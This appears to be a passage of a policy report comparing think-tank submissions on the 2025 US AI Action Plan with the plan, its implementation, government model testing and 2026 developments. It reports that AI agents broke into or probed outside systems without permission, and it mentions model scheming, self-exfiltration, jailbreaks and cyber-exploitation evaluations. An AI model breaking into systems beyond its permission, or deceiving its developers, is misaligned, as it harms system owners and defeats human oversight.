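The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) made third-party national security audits of advanced AI its "number one priority". It also recommended that the government insist on frontier developers taking part in emergency planning.

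ARI's proposals relied mostly on the government's power as a customer and landlord. AI companies with federal contracts would have to show that their most advanced models had strong safeguards against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence agencies would offer to test AI companies' defences by simulating attacks, and companies could refuse unless they wanted sensitive government contracts or leased federal land for data centres. ARI's proposed system for reporting AI incidents was voluntary.

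The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that mainly researches advanced AI, made the mildest demands on developers. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), it mostly asked for research, technical standards and voluntary testing. Its firmest demands concerned exports, such as controls on more types of chip and a requirement that cloud companies report their dealings with Chinese customers.

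| Group | Strongest demand on companies | How the government would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| FLI, as set out by Van Beek | Stop developing AI that could escape human control | A moratorium, with federal rules requiring off-switches |
| Center for AI Policy | Submit advanced AI to third-party audits | A new national security audit scheme |
| ARI | Show safeguards against weapons of mass destruction | Conditions in federal contracts |
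| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Report cloud sales to Chinese customers | Commerce Department reporting requirements |

ARI's approach was the easiest for the White House to use quickly, because agencies already write contracts. But a developer that did not want federal business could ignore most of it. FLI's moratorium would close that gap in principle, but Van Beek does not say which agency would impose it or under what law, so it is incomplete as a ready-made memo. He is more precise about persuasive AI, where he wants the Federal Trade Commission to investigate under its existing powers and Congress to authorise penalties.

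Groups also asked for the same legal step for different reasons. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, asked the government to designate frontier models as critical infrastructure so that developers would have to report cyber incidents, according to Lima-Strong. IAPS asked for a similar designation covering AI and advanced computing, mainly so that the Department of Homeland Security could give companies technical help and coordinate with them. The two proposals would look like agreement in a simple count, although only Encode sought the designation to impose a new duty on developers.

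### Safety in the language of competition

Many of these authors presented safety measures as ways to make American AI more reliable, secure and competitive, and they took much of their vocabulary from the executive order. ARI arranged its 26 recommendations under the order's three aims, "National Security", "Human Flourishing" and "Economic Competitiveness". It asked for a stronger AI Safety Institute under national security, to track dangerous abilities, and again under competitiveness, to help American AI "remain the global leader in reliability". There it also warned that China's equivalent institute already had top researchers.

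FAS told the White House that "without public trust, AI adoption will stall" and that AI accidents could erode that trust. It also reminded officials that Trump had started the federal inventory of AI uses in his first term. The Institute for Progress (IFP) described its research projects as a way to "positively shape the development of advanced AI" in the list that opens its submission, and gave their aim as "to solve AI reliability and security" in the heading above the projects. IFP argued that more reliable models would win American firms more customers abroad and be easier for the military to use.

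IAPS put some of the more unusual worries about advanced AI into familiar categories. It included "Model deception, scheming, and situational awareness" in a list of abilities relevant to national security that the government should learn to test for. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. IAPS listed "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control, under cybersecurity. Both are fears about losing control of AI, though readers who don't know the field may see them only as technical items.

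Van Beek used the administration's language to make much more radical requests. His first heading is about how to "protect the presidency" from an out-of-control AI or a rival authority. He justified the ban on superhuman persuasion by citing the order's call for AI free from "engineered social agendas". He also proposed a council of religious leaders to advise on AI. He had advised John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, for 20 years, so he presumably knew his audience.

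Not every group adapted its message. The Center for AI Policy supported American leadership but also wrote that a total loss of control could "disenfranchise, harm, and kill millions of people". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said so openly in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The institute asked for both coordination with China and continued American technological leadership, and argued that its recommendations would improve policy "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk".

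IFP had already combined security with faster construction in June 2024, when Biden was president, so Trump's victory does not explain all of this wording. The LessWrong post shows that at least some safety-minded people discussed the tactic, but not why any particular group chose its words.

There is a good case for writing this way. The officials who read the responses had to produce a plan for American dominance, so they could more easily use a memo that explained how safety would serve that goal. People with different fears can also support the same measure. Someone worried about Chinese spies and someone worried about a model escaping both have reason to protect the files that contain a trained model. Some of the economic arguments are also sound, and IFP made one that could persuade an official who doesn't believe in extinction risk. It pointed out that a developer who pays for protection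 against state-backed hackers may fall behind a rival who doesn't, so the market will provide too little security even if every company understands the danger.

The case against is that a policy's stated reason affects how officials carry it out. If they create a testing centre to compare American models with Chinese ones and check whether models help people make weapons, its staff may never have time to study whether models deceive their developers. Officials who accept safety tests because reliable products sell better may drop the tests once they delay a product.

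The race with China is also an argument that anyone can use. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the White House that letting AI companies train on copyrighted material was a "matter of national security" because Chinese developers faced no copyright limits. Safety-minded groups that stress the race help establish a premise that others can use against safety rules. Their emphasis on the race also leaves officials less well informed. Someone who read only the IFP and FAS submissions would learn a lot about theft, misuse and unreliable products, but very little about why some researchers think advanced AI could escape human control.

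The competitive wording seems harmless when the measure would be the same whatever the reason for it, as with protecting model files or studying how models work. It does more harm when the reason determines what officials test for or whom they will work with. Cooperation with China is the hardest case. CNAS tried to include it by asking the administration to narrow an existing US-China working group to technical problems, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, "without undermining America's AI lead". That request might fit in a plan about dominance, but a broader agreement to slow down together would be much harder to present as a way of winning.

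## How the July 2025 AI Action Plan compares with the submissions

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, four months after the request for advice closed. The 28-page document groups its recommendations under three pillars. The first and broadest, on innovation, has 58 recommendations, which cover deregulation, worker retraining, scientific data, interpretability, methods of testing AI and the government's own use of it. The second has 29 on infrastructure, including permits for data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories, skilled trades and cybersecurity. The third has 16 on diplomacy and security, including selling American AI abroad, export controls, dangerous abilities in frontier models and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

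The AI Action Plan contains 103 recommendations, the total the Wilson Center also uses. The White House gives a less exact figure of "over 90 Federal policy actions". One recommendation, on keeping national security tests of AI up to date, appears in identical words under both frontier models and biosecurity.

Several think tanks had asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan's full text, names CAISI in 17 of the 103 recommendations.

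AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the plan as "enacted", although it binds nobody. None of the plan's recommendations has a deadline or funding attached. Whitford (2025), in *Implementation uncertainty clouds US AI Action Plan*, contrasts this with Trump's first term, when he made AI policy through executive orders with firm deadlines. Many of the recommendations name a lead agency, as a good memo would, but in some the agency is only to "explore" or "consider" a step, which it could do without changing anything.

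Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, and unlike the plan, they bind agencies. One, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, implemented a recommendation that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "ideological bias". Another sped up federal permits for data centres, and the third set up a programme to export packages of American AI technology. None of the three dealt with interpretability, biosecurity or testing models for dangerous abilities. On those subjects, the safety-minded groups got at most a recommendation that agencies could ignore.

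### What studies of the comments found

Only one published study directly compares the comments with the plan. Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, considered about 755 comments from companies, non-profits, state and local governments, professional bodies and academics. They separated the plan's actions that matched a significant trend in the comments from those that seemed to come from the administration itself, and listed common requests that the plan left out.

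The comparison found that the plan promised three things organisations had wanted: investment in AI education and retraining, more power and data centres, and closer work between government and industry. The plan went further on data centres than most had asked, by proposing to cut environmental rules.

The plan left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and limits on high-risk uses of AI. It did not mention copyright even though nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who wrote in had raised it. Trump did discuss copyright in his speech announcing the plan, arguing that enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation.

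The IAPP attributed several other items mainly to the administration. Few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority. The plan also revived the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws, as far as the White House could without Congress. It told two independent regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to look for state rules or past enforcement decisions that might hold AI back. The IAPP thought the plan emphasised chip manufacturing, export controls and military AI more than the commenters had.

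The IAPP's comparison is a useful first reading, but it covers only broad themes. The IAPP does not say how many comments make a trend or give counts for any of its findings. Broad themes are also easy to match. Hardly any AI strategy would reject cooperation with industry, and the IAPP notes that Biden's AI order also promoted education and retraining. Commenters had also asked for at least one of the priorities that the IAPP lists as the administration's own. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found many requests for stronger export controls in the same comments.

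The IAPP's figure of 755 exactly matches the total number of responses minus those IFP counted as coming from individuals, so the IAPP probably used every response that did not come from an individual. IFP analysed 721 and may have left out the other 34 because they were hard to classify or had little content. Neither group explains the difference, which is under 5% and too small to affect their conclusions.

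In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied the comments more systematically. They finished it in June, before the plan came out, so it covers the proposals the White House received but not which ones it adopted. They read 45 submissions closely and had a Google language model sort all 10,068 by type of sender and by outlook. Each comment could receive two of six outlook labels, such as "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. In an initial check, an OpenAI model agreed with the Google model on about 99% of the sender types and about 85% of the outlooks.

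Companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, but older suppliers to business, such as IBM and Microsoft, stressed documentation and trust, while OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firms put speed first. Anthropic was the main company arguing for safety requirements. Civil society groups cared more about harm, accountability and civil liberties. In one of the sharpest disputes, many companies wanted federal law to override state AI rules, and many civil society groups opposed this.

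The paper is less informative about think tanks. Its "civil society" category holds 9,318 comments, including those from private individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology such as JPMorgan Chase, so artists worried about copyright dominate the totals. Of the safety-minded groups, only the Center for AI Policy was among the 45 read closely. The model may also have mislabeled some of the others, because Carvão and colleagues told it to choose "National Security Hawk" for comments that stressed American leadership in a global race, as many safety-minded groups had done. A second label could have recorded their concern about safety, but the model might equally have missed it.

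On the day the plan came out, Carvão (2025) described it as a blueprint for acceleration that put infrastructure and innovation ahead of regulation. That is a fair summary of its priorities, and the plan clearly sided with the companies on state laws. But it also contains measures that the working paper had associated with safety advocates, including government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

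*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how the United States, Australia and Colombia consulted the public on AI. It examines who took part, what each government did to inform people, and whether each showed that it had used the replies, and it concludes that none of the three was truly responsive. The paper makes a broader claim but is less relevant here than its title suggests, because its American case is a 2024 consultation, held under Biden, on AI models that anyone can download. That consultation drew 326 comments. The official in charge said his agency had "listened to concerns" without naming them, and the agency's final report did not show how the comments had affected it.

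Aaronson and Moreno test whether a government explains its use of comments, so they would miss an official who adopted an idea without saying so. They applied the test strictly. Australia published a response that linked public concerns to specific measures and set up a temporary group of expert advisers, but they did not count it as responsive. Their findings give a reason to expect little feedback from a consultation like the one on the AI Action Plan, but they cannot show whether the plan used the comments.

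Researchers can tell more directly whether the government accepted a suggestion when it concerns a formal regulation, because agencies write replies to the comments they receive. *DOCKET* (2026) used language models to assess such replies and found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. OSTP did not have to reply to the submissions it received, so outsiders have to infer from the plan's wording which suggestions it accepted.

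### The two main submissions, line by line

The table compares that wording with the 12 headed recommendations that IFP (2025) sent to the White House and the 22 from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A recommendation is "in the text" if the plan calls for its main action, even if the plan names a different agency or doesn't specify the size of the effort. It is "partly" there if the plan contains one of its steps, or a narrower or more tentative version. It is "absent" if the plan at most covers the same subject, and "contradicted" if the plan recommends something incompatible. A second score in brackets marks a case that a reasonable reader could score differently.

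| Group | Recommendation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | Special Compute Zones for large, secure data centres | Partly |
| IFP | Prizes for American open-source AI | Absent |
| IFP | Free or cheap hosting of open-source models for researchers | Absent (or partly) |
| IFP | A large interpretability programme | In the text |
| IFP | Research and standards for secure AI hardware | Partly (or absent) |
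| IFP | AI tools to prove that software is free of bugs | Absent |
| IFP | A highly secure pilot data centre run by the Defense Department | Partly |
| IFP | An AI Safety Institute focused on, and reporting to, national security officials | Partly (or in the text) |
| IFP | Easier immigration for AI specialists | Absent |
| IFP | Looser export limits for chips with security features | Partly (or absent) |
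| IFP | Export controls on chips suited to running AI models | Absent |
| IFP | More money and capacity for the export control agency | Partly (or absent) |
| FAS | A national initiative on explaining AI | In the text |
| FAS | AI and robotic laboratories for discovering materials | In the text |
| FAS | Shared datasets for the life sciences | Partly |
| FAS | A foundation to raise private money for NIST | Absent |
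| FAS | A visa for founders of AI companies | Absent |
| FAS | An online platform to help agencies buy AI | In the text (or partly) |
| FAS | A centre to help state and local governments buy and use AI | Absent |
| FAS | A corps of AI specialists in the health department | Absent (or partly) |
| FAS | More teachers, trained for AI | Partly (or absent) |
| FAS | Standard measures and forecasts of AI's energy use | Absent |
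| FAS | Security checks on commercial data brokers | Absent |
| FAS | Privacy-protecting ways to share federal data | Partly |
| FAS | Standards for sharing health data | Absent (or partly) |
| FAS | An early warning system for dangerous AI abilities | Partly (or absent) |
| FAS | A voluntary hub for reporting AI incidents | Partly |
| FAS | Legal protection for independent AI researchers | Absent |
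| FAS | A research network for detecting synthetic content | Partly (or absent) |
| FAS | Tests of AI-driven biological threats | In the text |
| FAS | Support for the AI Safety Institute | In the text |
| FAS | A permanent National AI Research Resource | In the text (or partly) |
| FAS | Preservation of the federal inventory of AI uses | Partly (or absent) |
| FAS | More support for AI and computing at the Energy Department | Partly |

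The plan includes six of the FAS recommendations in full, eight in part and eight not at all. For IFP, it includes one in full, six in part and five not at all. Of the 34 recommendations combined, seven appear in full, 14 appear in part and 13 are absent, and the plan contradicts none. Thirteen of these classifications are doubtful. Depending on how they are settled, the number included in full could range from five to eight, and the number absent from 10 to 20. The count of full matches is therefore fairly firm, but the division between partial matches and absences is much less certain.

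FAS's closer match with the plan does not necessarily mean that the White House preferred its ideas. In two of its six full matches, FAS had asked the government to keep and strengthen existing programs: the AI Safety Institute and the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power. IFP tended to put several demands under one heading, which made a full match harder. Its Special Compute Zones proposal, for example, combined faster permits and federal help with a duty on companies to protect their models. The plan includes faster permits and the use of federal land, and it calls for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of data centres, but it does not make companies promise better security in return for help.

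Both groups had proposed a research effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project to study how AI models work. The plan recommends a programme led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. FAS had suggested DARPA, the National Science Foundation and NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI. This is the clearest match in the table, but the plan gives no budget, so the programme could be far smaller than either group proposed.

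FAS and the plan sometimes use the same term for different proposals. FAS wanted a federal "Center of Excellence" to advise state and local governments on buying and using AI. The plan also recommends "AI Centers of Excellence", but these are places where researchers and companies can try out AI tools with regulators' support. The two proposals for a procurement platform are closer, but FAS had in mind a guide to rules and good practice, whereas the plan's "toolbox" is mainly a way for agencies to choose among AI models while complying with privacy and transparency laws.

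The plan does not recommend any change to immigration, although IFP had listed 12 steps and FAS had proposed a new visa. It also avoids requests to Congress, so it leaves out FAS's proposed foundation for NIST and IFP's ideas for raising the export control agency's budget. Of FAS's five recommendations on security and safety, the plan fully includes only the tests for biological threats. It partly includes three others and omits legal protection for independent researchers. The plan has the government examine frontier models in partnership with their developers, but it sets up no channel for developers to report a dangerous new ability as soon as they find it, which was the core of FAS's proposed early warning system.

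Other respondents could claim some of the same matches. Anthropic, whose requests had overlapped with those of the safety-minded think tanks, stated that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect Anthropic's response" to the same request for information. The statement appears in the White House's collection of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

### How FAS judged the plan

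FAS published its assessment on 28 July, five days after the plan came out. In it, Stephenson and colleagues welcomed the plan's support for interpretability and its attention to national security risks. They saw echoes of Day One proposals in the sections on scientific datasets and materials discovery and in the procurement toolbox. These are mostly the items that score well in the table.

FAS included focused research organisations among the plan's promising ideas, but it had proposed them in its 2020 memo, not in the 22 recommendations it sent in March. It also said that its earlier work on early warning and incident reporting could help the government carry out what the plan recommended, but did not say that the plan had adopted either. Apart from a complaint about measuring environmental effects, FAS's verdict does not discuss the recommendations that the plan left out.

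FAS mostly criticized things the White House had added. The plan tells agencies that fund AI to consider a state's AI rules, and to limit funding if those rules might "hinder the effectiveness" of a grant. It also says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. FAS thought the standard so unclear that officials could use it to block almost any state rule they disliked. It argued that, without national standards, states were the place to work out good practice.

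The White House also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. According to the IAPP, a significant number of commenters had wanted to keep or extend the framework. FAS objected that bias in AI is measurable and well documented, can affect health care, housing and hiring, and harms rural communities, among others. It also thought that removing the references to climate change would take away a way to manage the resource demands of large AI systems.

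FAS's third objection was to the rule against buying ideologically biased models. Developers affect what a model says through training data, later adjustments and standing instructions, and nobody fully understands how these combine. Stephenson and colleagues pointed out that there is no standard definition of an ideologically unbiased model, so agencies could misuse the rule or apply it badly. They suggested more transparency about how models work instead.

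None of these objections affects the scores, because neither FAS nor IFP had made a recommendation about state funding, the wording of the framework or political bias in models. A count that starts from the submissions can show which proposals the White House took or ignored, but it misses unwelcome measures that the White House added, so a think tank could find half its ideas in a plan and still consider the plan harmful overall. FAS warned that some measures could undermine important guardrails and that cuts to government programmes worked against the plan's own goals, but it did not call the plan harmful overall.

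### What agencies had done by August 2026

In the most complete audit of what followed, the Wilson Center looked for public evidence on every recommendation, with a cut-off of 27 August 2026, thirteen months after the plan came out.

The Wilson Center found that the administration had completed 7 of the 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54, or 59% in total. Another 9 were in progress, and it could not verify the remaining 33. That is a lot of activity for a document with no deadlines, but the Wilson Center counted public outputs rather than results, and a partial output could be as modest as the first draft of a NIST security standard for AI data centres.

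Some of the 33 unverifiable recommendations may still have been carried out. Military and intelligence agencies were responsible for many of the plan's tasks and may have done some of them in secret. The Wilson Center accepted only what it could confirm publicly, so its audit probably understates such work. This test also favours documents, because agencies usually publish them but may never publish evidence of how people used them.

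Even so, results lagged behind the documents. The Labor Department published a guide to AI skills, opened an apprenticeship website and announced about $50 million in retraining grants, but the audit found much less evidence that workers had completed the training. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its AI export programme but had not publicly named any winning packages. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion for power line upgrades, but the record did not yet show any new transmission capacity.

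Part of the explanation is that an agency can issue guidance or call for proposals on its own authority, but it needs others to build infrastructure or export technology. A power line requires money, permits, contractors and a utility, and exporting a package of AI technology requires a company, a lender and a foreign government to agree. The Wilson Center attributed the slow progress on infrastructure more to the general difficulty of building in the United States than to any fault of the administration. Thirteen months is also a short time to finish a large construction project.

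The plan's wording also affected how easily agencies could carry it out. An agency can complete many of the recommendations by publishing a document, such as a new national strategy for AI research, tax guidance from the Treasury or formal comments on court rules about deepfakes. Others require changes beyond a document, but the plan gives agencies no money to make them. In July 2025, the IAPP doubted whether NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Education Department could do their share after changes to their structure and funding. FAS had raised similar doubts about budgets and staff.

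Sometimes the private sector moved towards one of the plan's goals while the government did not. The plan proposed a financial market in computing power so that start-ups and universities could buy it without long contracts. By August 2026 there was no such federal market, but Nvidia and six financial institutions had announced preliminary agreements to create platforms for financing AI computing. An audit of agencies would record no federal success here, even if a market eventually appeared.

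The Wilson Center proposed that the next review assess results, such as workers trained, power delivered and export deals financed. It also suggested that Congress require the administration to publish regular reports on all 103 recommendations. The plan did not require such reports.

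## Proposals for government testing of AI models

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, began in November 2023 as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. When think tanks wrote to the White House in March 2025, its future was in doubt. Congress had never established it in law, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

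### What IFP and FAS asked for

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that national security officials would need timely information about what American and foreign AI models could do, including unreleased models, because AI was becoming relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. It said someone in government had to be able to examine a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and code, then work with weapons and hacking specialists to interpret the results.

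IFP argued that few people could test AI models. The leading developers knew so much more than outside researchers that existing government offices were poorly equipped for the job. But the AI Safety Institute had already recruited a strong technical team, and its parent agency, NIST, could hire more flexibly and pay more than much of the government. Companies also trusted NIST, which mattered because no federal law required developers to hand over unreleased models, and they might be more reluctant to show them to a regulator or an intelligence agency.

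The drawback was that NIST specialises in measurement and has no particular national security mission. Without clear demand from the White House, IFP expected the institute to drift towards writing guidelines like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It therefore wanted the commerce secretary or the National Security Council to give the institute three tasks:

1. Work out what American and adversary models can do, using technical information such as unreleased weights, research findings and the specifications of foreign chips.
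2. Predict what those abilities mean for national security, and report on them to the officials who make the decisions.
3. Advise on the technical side of policy, such as the thresholds in export controls.

An official could have done all this with one written instruction, without a new law or office. But IFP did not estimate the cost or explain how the institute would get an unreleased model if the developer refused.

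The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asked for less change, proposing no new mission or reporting line for the institute. It wanted the plan to treat the institute as "a pillar of AI policy." It argued that the institute's tests and standards made foreign customers more willing to adopt American models, and noted that bills to write the institute into law had support from both parties.

FAS's more original request was an early warning system. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues had developed the idea in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (June 2024). A dual-use capability is one that helps both attackers and defenders, such as finding flaws in software. In FAS's version, a developer that discovers such a capability in its model reports it confidentially to a government clearinghouse. The White House then has the relevant agencies form working groups with companies and other outsiders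 to try to reduce the danger or use the capability for defense. If a model could find flaws in a popular web browser, for example, the browser's maker could repair them before criminals had access to a similar model.

The proposal became weaker between 2024 and 2025. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, which Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee wrote for FAS's legislative sprint, proposed that Congress require developers of advanced models to report the results of their dual-use tests to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In the March 2025 version, developers "could" report their results, and "a government agency" could receive them. This change meant the proposal could be adopted without Congress, but it also let developers withhold results they wanted to hide. The later version also didn't name the responsible agency, which FAS normally tells its memo authors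 to do.

Much of this built on existing government work. While Biden was still president, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced formal collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. The institute had also tested a model with its British counterpart before the model was released. IFP and FAS were partly asking Trump to keep a Biden programme, which was a harder request politically than it appears.

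### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025 and kept it inside NIST. In the AI Action Plan, the White House then told CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, which is close to the mission IFP had proposed. The plan did not set up the direct line to security officials that IFP also wanted.

The plan also gave CAISI jobs that neither group had stressed, including helping other agencies test the AI they buy. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) reports that the centre signed an agreement with the General Services Administration in March 2026. CAISI was to help write methods for checking an AI system before an agency adopts it and develop tools for measuring how well it works afterwards.

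Funding was a bigger problem for the centre than its legal position. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million for CAISI, within a larger increase for NIST's AI work. That is about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also judged the centre underfunded. IFP had chosen NIST partly because it could pay well, but that advantage is limited if the centre can afford only a small staff.

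### What the published evaluations measured

CAISI's best-known public work is a series of reports on Chinese models. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in 2025 and covered performance, cost, security and censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in November. Three reports from 2026 show how the centre's abilities had grown.

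The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

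1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the results, with a model expected to succeed half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. It then converted each model's ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task.

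CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 were almost level in mathematics, but on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek solved 44% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 78%. DeepSeek could not have trained on those private tasks, which makes the result more credible, but outsiders can't check them. CAISI also fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. CAISI did find DeepSeek cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

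CAISI examined misuse more closely in its report on GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall ability similar to that of an American model from December 2025 and its cyber ability similar to that of one from February 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. It seemed to resist jailbreaks, or prompts designed to defeat safeguards, better than other open Chinese models. This resistance offers limited protection, because people who run an open model on their own computers can get around even robust safeguards.

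CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested the third model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases, but Kimi K3 never did. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this success shows a danger to small, badly protected networks rather than to well-run ones.

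The institutes published these results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and shortly before it was due to release the weights. That gave defenders a few days' notice, somewhat like the early warning FAS wanted. But the government had found the ability through its own tests, and attackers learned of it at the same time as everyone else.

The headline findings all concern ability, cost and safeguards. None addresses whether a model would deceive its developers, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked the government to learn to test for. The reports also cover only foreign models, which is half of IFP's first task. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, but the public has seen few of the results. There are good reasons to keep results private, since a company may not share a model if the government will publish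 its weaknesses, but outsiders can then judge the centre mainly by its work on China.

It is unclear whether agencies use the test findings. The Wilson Center's audit of the plan found no public record of them affecting purchases, the protection of critical infrastructure or other decisions. It suggested that this might be partly because the AI industry itself is confused about how relevant benchmarks are. The agreement with the General Services Administration could eventually give agencies a regular way to use CAISI's methods. The testing programme is running, but there is not yet evidence that it is effective.

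### How Mythos changed the policy

In spring 2026 the White House became much more interested in testing. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that could find and exploit software weaknesses. People involved in the discussions told the Wilson Center that the company's leaders had described it to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon". By early May CAISI had announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that future models should go through a process that proves them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

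The order that followed in June was milder. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), it called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

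On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after some of the company's partners reported jailbreaks that defeated its safeguards. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, as the newsletter *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* noted. Both models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) said the White House's approach had "veered from" the plan and left the market uncertain.

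Concern then moved from hackers to the models themselves when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed in September that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including US government websites in OpenAI's case. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" that month, but on 29 September he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senate Republicans had blocked attempts to fast-track two bills that would have imposed binding safeguards.

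The accord had no published timetable until 3 December, when the White House said the six companies would set up safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The companies must therefore choose their auditors before they know the standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

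In October, CAISI's successor, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also published advice with two security agencies on AI agents that get out of control. The centre's new name uses "super intelligence", the term the administration had begun to use for AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test powerful agents. They include technical controls, monitoring, shutting down an agent and, in the ninth practice, notifying the government. The advice covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures.

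### Which of these steps had a think tank proposed?

Each of the main steps resembles something that a think tank had suggested by March 2025, but the form is usually different.

| Step in 2026 | Closest earlier proposal | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| June order on early access to models | IFP: have the AI Safety Institute study unreleased models for security officials | Neither obliges companies to take part. The order sets a period of up to 30 days, and the details of the framework are secret. |
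| Export controls on Anthropic's models, 12 June | CNAS: give the government explicit authority to keep a dangerous model from adversaries if safeguards fail | Binding. Commerce used a general export power after the jailbreaks came to light, whereas CNAS wanted a specific authority in place beforehand. |
| Outside auditors, under the September accord and December deadlines | Center for AI Policy: third-party national security audits of advanced AI | Voluntary. Companies hire their own auditors, with no national audit scheme behind them. |
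| October advice to notify the government of incidents | FAS: an early warning system and a voluntary incident hub | Voluntary in both. The advice covers agents that misbehave, not the discovery of a dangerous new ability. |

The export control is the most striking match because CNAS had described almost exactly the situation that arose. Commerce could act without the specific authority CNAS wanted, but the episode supports CNAS's argument for preparing early, since companies could have known what to expect if a rule had already been in place.

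The early warning system is the least complete of the four. A developer that finds its model can now design a pathogen still has no dedicated federal clearinghouse to tell, and there are no standing working groups to take up the report. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, but its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists sharing incident information as future work.

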